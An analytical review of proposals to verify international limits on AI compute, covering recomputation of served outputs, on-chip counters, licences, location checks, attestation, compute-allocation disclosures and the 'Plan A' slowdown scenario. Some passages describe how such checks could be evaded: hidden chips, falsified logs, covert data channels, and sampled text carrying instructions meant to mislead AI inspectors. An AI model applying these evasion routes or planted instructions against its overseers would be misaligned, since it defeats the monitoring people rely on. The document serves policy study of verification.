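| Accounting for unused capacity | No published test | The whole method |
| Computers for evaluating samples | Similar devices for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version for AI, with several computers checking each other |
| Physical shielding | Secure rooms for government secrets | Cheap shielding for whole data centres |

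The system also cannot detect anything in a data centre that the verifier does not know about. A government could build a copy of the system and practise defeating it in secret. Cankaya responds that such an attacker would have to evade every layer each time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. This is a reasonable argument for using several layers, but nobody has tested it against a determined team with a copy of the system.

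### Protecting users and model weights

In Cankaya's design, users' text and the model's weights never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives hashes and a very short result, such as confirmation that a sample passed.

The computers that evaluate the samples have access to everything, so no single party would control them all. There would be at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. They would have no outside connection except a few controlled links, and a result could leave only if all of them agreed.

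The prover would receive a copy of every message sent to the verifier. The copying device can be as simple as fused glass fibres, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. The prover's equipment would also resend each message at a time the prover chooses, so that the verifier's computer could not hide information in the timing.

A small leak would remain because the verifier's computer could be programmed to disagree when it shouldn't. Each false disagreement could convey one bit, so the two sides would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

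Users get less protection from the company that serves them. To allow later checks, the company has to keep their prompts and answers, or be able to reproduce them exactly, for as long as the verifier may ask for them. A company that promised to delete conversations after 30 days could not allow checks of them a year later.

Recomputation also cannot detect the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because the approved model would reproduce the answers. To catch such misuse, Cankaya suggests having AI inspectors read the sampled text inside the closed system and report only a verdict. The inspectors could make mistakes, and the text might contain instructions meant to mislead them.

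The cryptographic methods differ in how much of a model they keep secret. Full zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights, but most require the prover to reveal the model's architecture. Anchuri and colleagues' lightweight proofs reveal some weights with every check. In a network with 4,000 neurons in each layer, a verifier would need to check 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching one false neuron, which would reveal about 95% of the weights. This does not matter for an open-weight model, but it would be unacceptable to a company that keeps its weights secret. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge techniques to their protocol and expect it would still be much faster than full proofs.

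### When a check fails

A failed check does not show why the server failed it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A test like Token-DiFR would probably have flagged Claude's answers, even though Anthropic was not trying to deceive anyone.

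A treaty that treated every such failure as a violation would soon collapse, but accepting every claim of a technical fault would leave little risk in cheating. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure in which the prover discloses more and more until they can settle whether the cause was error or deceit, but he has not worked out what that procedure would be.

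## Engineering reviews and proposals for verified limits

Cankaya keeps most of the checking equipment outside the chips because rival states are unlikely to trust each other's hardware. Other engineers want to build the checks into the chips. Their designs count a chip's operations, require a renewable licence for it to run, confirm its location, or have it sign a statement of what software it has loaded. Only the signed statement can identify a serving job directly. The other designs suit a government that wants to control chips regardless of what they run, but are less useful to one that wants to allow serving while limiting training.

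### Counters and licences

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations and memory accesses. In his April 2026 review of hardware mechanisms, Ansari considers these counters the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating, because they are debugging tools that software can reach through the firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a more tamper-resistant design, in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits in the same tamper-proof case as the AI chip. It would monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip, and add up the work of many chips without counting any of it twice. As of Ansari's review, nobody had built one or published how much it would slow the chip.

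A limit on total operations would affect training more than serving, even though the total doesn't show what the operations were for. Suppose each H100 had an allowance of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP a month. A chip doing decode at 5% of its peak speed would use about 1.3 × 10²⁰ a month and stay under the limit, while a chip training at 40% of peak would reach it in six days. But an owner of 100,000 H100s could still put 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP into training every month, twice the EU's threshold. The allowance would also penalise efficient serving, since an operator who ran large batches would use it up sooner.

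The guarantee processor could do better because it has access to the data as well as the total. Under one option in the design, the operator declares the graph of calculations that make up a job. The graph for a serving job would contain forward passes and no step that changes the weights, so an undeclared backward pass should stand out. Ansari reports that the design could support claims that a chip did *not* perform certain operations, though the approach is at an early stage.

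Licensing enforces a usage limit as well as counting usage. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks sit across the chip. Each block generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs it. The block checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer wired in and, if it is valid, accepts a new usage allowance. An old licence should not be reusable, because the random number has changed. When the allowance reaches zero, the block shuts off logic that the chip needs, and the chip starts making errors. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

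Ansari also describes a milder scheme from RAND, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its arithmetic speed. This would ruin a training run but might barely affect a single user of a served model. When an H100 serves a model with 70 gigabytes of active weights, memory speed is the bottleneck until about 295 conversations run at once. At 1% of its arithmetic speed, the chip could still generate text for two or three conversations at the normal rate, although it would take over a minute to read a 10,000-token prompt instead of 0.7 seconds. To stop small-scale serving, the scheme would have to slow the memory too.

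### Location and attestation

Location checks rely on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 30 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the key and installs it in a device near the server.

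Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimate that a network of several dozen servers for checking chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This low cost makes location checks the on-chip mechanism closest to use, and the Chip Security Act would require a similar check in exported chips. Location checks do not show what a chip is running.

Attestation can show what a chip runs. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. At startup the chip checks that its firmware is genuine, and it can then sign a hash of the software it has loaded. If the verifier already knows that this hash belongs to a program that only serves models, and a second hash covers the weights, the verifier can establish that the chip is serving a particular model. If the operator has written new software, the verifier can't determine what it does from the hash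 alone.

The H100 supports confidential computing, which Nvidia built to protect cloud customers from each other and from their provider. Extending it to frontier models is harder because they run on many linked chips. In his April review, Ansari reports, relying on an earlier source, that Nvidia's version did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, but that Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. In his second review, a September review of serving tools, he finds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents confidential inference, and that Google sells confidential computing but does not offer it for requests to Gemini.

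| Mechanism | What it does | Can it tell serving from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation counter | Records the amount of computation | No |
| Licence | Stops or slows a chip when it expires | No |
| Location check | Sets a maximum distance from a server | No |
| Attestation | Identifies the software, and possibly the weights | Yes, if the verifier knows the software |
| Guarantee processor | Watches instructions and data | Probably, but nobody had built one by April 2026 |

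All of these have to withstand attacks by an owner who has physical possession of the chip. Ansari sorts such owners into three tiers. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly attack the software, and existing protections can deal with much of that. A well-funded criminal group could measure a chip's power use to work out its keys. A state could open chips and edit their circuits in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be extremely expensive. Ansari worries more that a state could insert a hidden weakness at the factory, which would affect every chip in that production run.

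He concludes that chips need not be tamper-proof, as long as cheating costs a company more than complying and a state that attacks its own chips leaves traces an inspector could find. This seems right for large fleets but is less reassuring for serving, where a state that unlocked only a few dozen chips could run a copy of a forbidden model.

### Twenty hardware tools and twenty serving tools

Each of Ansari's reviews rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For a treaty with its own inspectors, his six core hardware mechanisms are on-chip counters, proof that a model came from a declared training run, the guarantee processor, off-switches, physical inspection, and controls on chipmaking supplies. He finds that the first four still need basic development. Physical inspection faces no technical obstacle, but it takes a lot of people and cannot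 run continuously.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If the work had begun when his review came out, the mechanisms would have been widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari guesses that governments could lose the ability to impose such designs by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one, as chipmaking spreads to more countries and developers learn to train on scattered machines.

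The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic. If world computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold in the two years after a mandate would provide about 85% of the total by the end of that period. The other 15% would lack the mechanism, which would matter little for a cap on frontier training but a great deal for a ban on serving a particular model.

In the serving review, Ansari finds that 15 of the 20 mechanisms have commercial building blocks in use today, including token counts, account identity, output filters, rate limits and ways to suspend a running service. These building blocks do not by themselves make a working safeguard. For example, Anthropic lets customers choose whether inference runs in the United States or anywhere, and Ansari counts such regional controls as deployable. The available records show where a provider admitted and routed a request,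 but they do not prove which chips answered it. He also counts reports of capability tests as a verification mechanism, although companies can write these reports about their own models.

Ansari tests each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary: four roles (developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies the model) at three levels of capability. Of the 240 combinations of mechanism and adversary, 154 apply. His ratings add up to 38 combinations in which the mechanism is adequate, 68 in which it is partly adequate and 48 in which it is inadequate. No mechanism is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state, because the deployer runs the servers. It writes the logs, operates the filters and controls the off-switch, so a government that serves a model itself can falsify or disable all of them.

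The ratings are one person's judgement, and nobody else checked those in the hardware review. For the serving review, a second rater independently scored seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 with partial credit for near misses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Without partial credit, kappa is 0.53, which is only moderate agreement.

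Seven items are too few for either number to mean much. The two disagreements, over signing agents' tool calls and monitoring models' visible reasoning, are more informative because the second rater was stricter both times. On those stricter ratings, 13 of the 20 mechanisms would be deployable instead of 15. Nobody has rechecked the 13 mechanisms outside the group of seven. The totals also depend on how Ansari divided the list. He counts general token accounting separately from accounting for reasoning tokens and caches, though a company could reasonably regard both as one billing system.

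The two reviews also don't show that serving is easier to govern than training. The hardware review counts a mechanism as deployable if it has a working prototype or production system, while the serving review requires only a commercial component that a full mechanism could use, even though Ansari describes the two scales as identical. The hardware review also rates workload classification as deployable with cooperative providers, partly based on the 95% figure that did not separate training from serving. The reviews are useful lists of what exists and what is missing, but policy should not rely heavily on their counts.

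### Reporting what all the chips do

Some proposals start with information companies could report now. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would prefer that companies publish the results but considers verification more important.

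He wants to slow the development of more capable AI, an approach he calls pacing. He favours a cap on the compute used for AI research, and gives 10% of the total as an example. He argues that delaying large training runs would not be enough, because researchers would keep finding better methods in the meantime. Those methods would accumulate and produce a sudden jump when the runs resumed, and rivals could steal them. Slowing the research also means limiting experiments, many of which are small or consist largely of inference.

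To enforce such a cap, auditors have to know what the rest of the compute is used for. Suppose a company has a million chips and may use 100,000 for AI research. It could cheat by labelling research as customer service, or by using chips that the auditors don't know about. If it misused just 5% of its chips in either way, it would have 150,000 chips for research, 50% more than the cap allows. An error of the same size in accounting for the other chips would matter more under a tighter cap.

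Lifland argues that this applies even to rules that never mention compute. Suppose a company must wait three months before using a new model internally. Auditors would have to confirm that none of its internal jobs ran the model and that no unlisted chips were involved. They would also have to check that its researchers were not getting the same help through a public service, whether the company's own or a competitor's. A rule requiring monitors on all agents has the same weakness if the company can run unmonitored agents on chips nobody is watching.

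#### The trouble with categories

The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that governments could verify now or soon. This is plausible for the amount, but allocation is much harder to verify once AI systems do a large part of the research. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic says that about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering inside the company at any moment. An agent improving Anthropic's training code runs the same kind of forward passes as an agent fixing a customer's payroll software. Power meters, network limits and recomputation cannot distinguish the two, so an auditor, or an AI inspector working for one, would have to read the agents' text.

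Token volume helps somewhat with detection. If each of those agents generated 100 tokens a second, they would produce about 260 billion tokens a day in total. A company could hardly hide that much in a service handling a trillion tokens a day, but it might be able to in one handling 20 trillion.

Safety work raises another question of definition. Scripps News reports that Anthropic devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Under a 10% cap on AI research, it would matter a lot whether monitoring research agents counted as research, safety or neither. A company might also describe work that makes its models more capable as safety research, sometimes accurately.

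The figures companies now publish are too coarse for any of this. Anthropic's share prospectus combines spending on training, research and internal use, and Tom's Hardware notes that the prospectus does not disclose how the company decides the split between training, research and serving. Spending is also a poor unit for a cap, because a company could move research to its cheapest chips. Chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of each chip, would be better, and the schedulers that assign jobs to machines should already record most of the data needed to calculate them.

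Lifland reports medium confidence in the whole argument. His case for verifying compute is stronger than his case for the 10% cap, because almost any limit short of switching off the chips would need the same accounts. A regulator could tell from even rough accounts whether a company was moving chips from customers to research, and a company that lied to its auditors would have to keep the lie consistent across reports.

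### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published in July 2026, applies this kind of accounting to the whole world. The scenario presents the group's recommendation, called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay AI far beyond human ability from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move nearly all chips, new and existing, into licensed data centres that each side could audit.

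*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that companies could still use existing models for inference, products and safety work while the agreement constrained dangerous new training runs. *Executive summary*, another outside account of the plan, says the world would temporarily stop training new models, probably through "inference-only verification", which would require data centres to prove that they were running models and not training them. After negotiations, training would resume under a capability ceiling that both countries raised together.

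The plan relies largely on equipment around the chips, such as the network limits, taps and recomputation tested in small experiments. Astral Codex Ten can therefore estimate that the technology would take only one or two years to prepare, much less than Ansari's estimate for on-chip mechanisms. The shorter estimate still looks optimistic. Lucid Computing, which builds such equipment, plans a demonstrator with 16 H100s and says that the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is unsolved. Scher (2025), who reviewed the available mechanisms for possible treaties, gives only rough development times and calls verification research "nascent".

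Inference-only verification also needs a rule for what counts as inference. Recomputation can confirm that a declared program produced a recorded output, but somebody has to decide whether the program is acceptable. The simplest rule is to approve a list of models and serving programs and forbid everything else. A hospital would then need permission to fine-tune an approved model on its own records, as would a company to fix a fault by changing the weights.

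#### Hidden chips

Checks on declared data centres cannot reveal what happens in undeclared ones, as Lucid Computing also concedes. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have sales records. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes an estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

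In absolute terms, the reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is between the amounts Anthropic and OpenAI were using at the end of 2025. If a secret project could link all of these chips and run them at 40% of their peak speed, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days. If each chip generated 100 tokens a second, together they would produce 13 trillion tokens a day. At the power use of an H100, they would draw around 1.5 gigawatts, so the project would have to spread them over many sites or use more efficient chips. The median does not account for the chance that the other side finds some of them.

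Ansari lists several ways to look for undeclared sites, including electricity records, infrared images of waste heat, and trade data that reveal unusual flows of chips. None requires new hardware, but all are better at finding a large site than many small ones.

Hidden chips also limit how much the checks on declared sites can achieve. If 1.4% of the world's compute is hidden, once the checks have slowed training on declared chips by a factor of about 70, the hidden chips can do as much forbidden training as all the declared ones. Stricter checks after that point bring smaller gains, and negotiators might do better to focus on finding the hidden chips.

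A secret project could also use the two groups of chips together. In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts can take two-thirds of the chip time, so a project that got its rollouts from an ordinary, approved service could reserve its hidden chips for updating the weights and get up to three times as much training out of them. Restricting the service to a list of approved models would make this less effective, because the service could not run the project's updated model. The service could still produce text for that model to learn from, and each request would look like ordinary use.

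Astral Codex Ten says that a project with the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, meaning AI that rapidly improves itself. This timeline depends on research methods as much as on chips, so leaks from legitimate laboratories could shorten it considerably. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the group's members disagreed about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

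#### Dry tinder

In *Additional research for Plan A*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan would build up "dry tinder". Licensed data centres would hold more and more chips, and if the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly use them for the research it had prevented. Serving fleets pose a particular risk because switching them to research can require only loading different software.

The group replies that methods leak to secret projects but chips do not. It therefore wants declared compute to grow quickly, so that the hidden share stays small, while the agreement holds back progress in methods. It also concedes that a version of the plan that limits compute would be easier to enforce. Removing the fast network between groups of serving chips would help under either version, because an owner who left the agreement would have to buy and install new equipment before starting a large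 conventional training run, giving other countries time to respond. Removing the network would do less against research that consists mainly of running agents.

Astral Codex Ten takes the risk of collapse seriously. Its examples include New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the nuclear deal with Iran. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The Iran deal lasted barely two years. Because of this risk, Plan A is supposed to finish its work within a decade or two. The more immediate obstacle is that no government has adopted it. *Additional research for Plan A* admits that the plan probably won't happen, because it needs the US government to change course.

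### Assurance and secrets

Nuclear agreements are the usual model for proposals like this. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, visits sites, and takes environmental samples to look for undeclared work. Ansari compares these measures to chip registries, inspections and power monitoring for AI. He also notes that border equipment can detect radioactive material but not chips, that anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies, and that the nuclear system took decades to build.

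An inspector who learns enough to be sure that a country is complying may also learn secrets that weaken the country, and Ansari finds that every method of protecting privacy weakens verification somewhat. When inspectors verify inference, each increase in assurance exposes something new. A count of chips reveals a country's capacity, and a list of sites gives an enemy targets. Allocation reports show which companies are preparing new models. Checking which model answered a request requires access to its weights, and checking the purpose of the request requires reading what a customer wrote.

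*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the main reply, a closed system like Cankaya's that examines the records and releases only a short answer in an agreed format. If it works, it largely removes the need to expose data in order to give assurance. But a government has to believe that the system has no hidden way to send data out. A company could accept that risk more easily for ordinary customer service than a military could for its own systems.

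In their Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) deliberately make pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be. They argue that whether states can reach an agreement may depend on whether they can verify it, so investing in verification today affects which agreements will be politically possible later. This reverses the usual order, in which governments agree on a limit and then ask engineers how to check it.

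### Preparing without agreeing on a limit

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and their colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, without endorsing a slowdown. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing exceed the harm, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make an agreement if they needed one. They also recommend more public information about automated AI research and a longer American lead over China.

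If a slowdown became necessary, they would first define how much automated research is too dangerous. Once a company passed that point, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Serving would therefore grow under their version of pacing. The government would need to know that the resources had moved, and Lifland's disclosures would measure something close to that.

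Fist and colleagues disagree with Lifland about when to act. He wants companies to begin pacing as soon as possible, while they want steps that would be worthwhile even if automated research proved harmless. One of their tests is that a policy should not create a regulatory system that officials or a few companies could easily misuse. Plan A does badly on this test. If nearly all AI chips were in licensed data centres, someone the large cloud companies had refused could no longer easily rent a server elsewhere to run an open-weight model, and the two governments running the licensing system would decide who could.

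The plan's supporters can answer that it is meant for an emergency in which the alternative is an uncontrolled race. This defense works only if the emergency is real, and a government would have to judge that before it had the audited figures on AI research that Lifland proposes. Allocation reports are a more modest start, because they would give officials evidence about the pace of automated research without control over who may use a chip.
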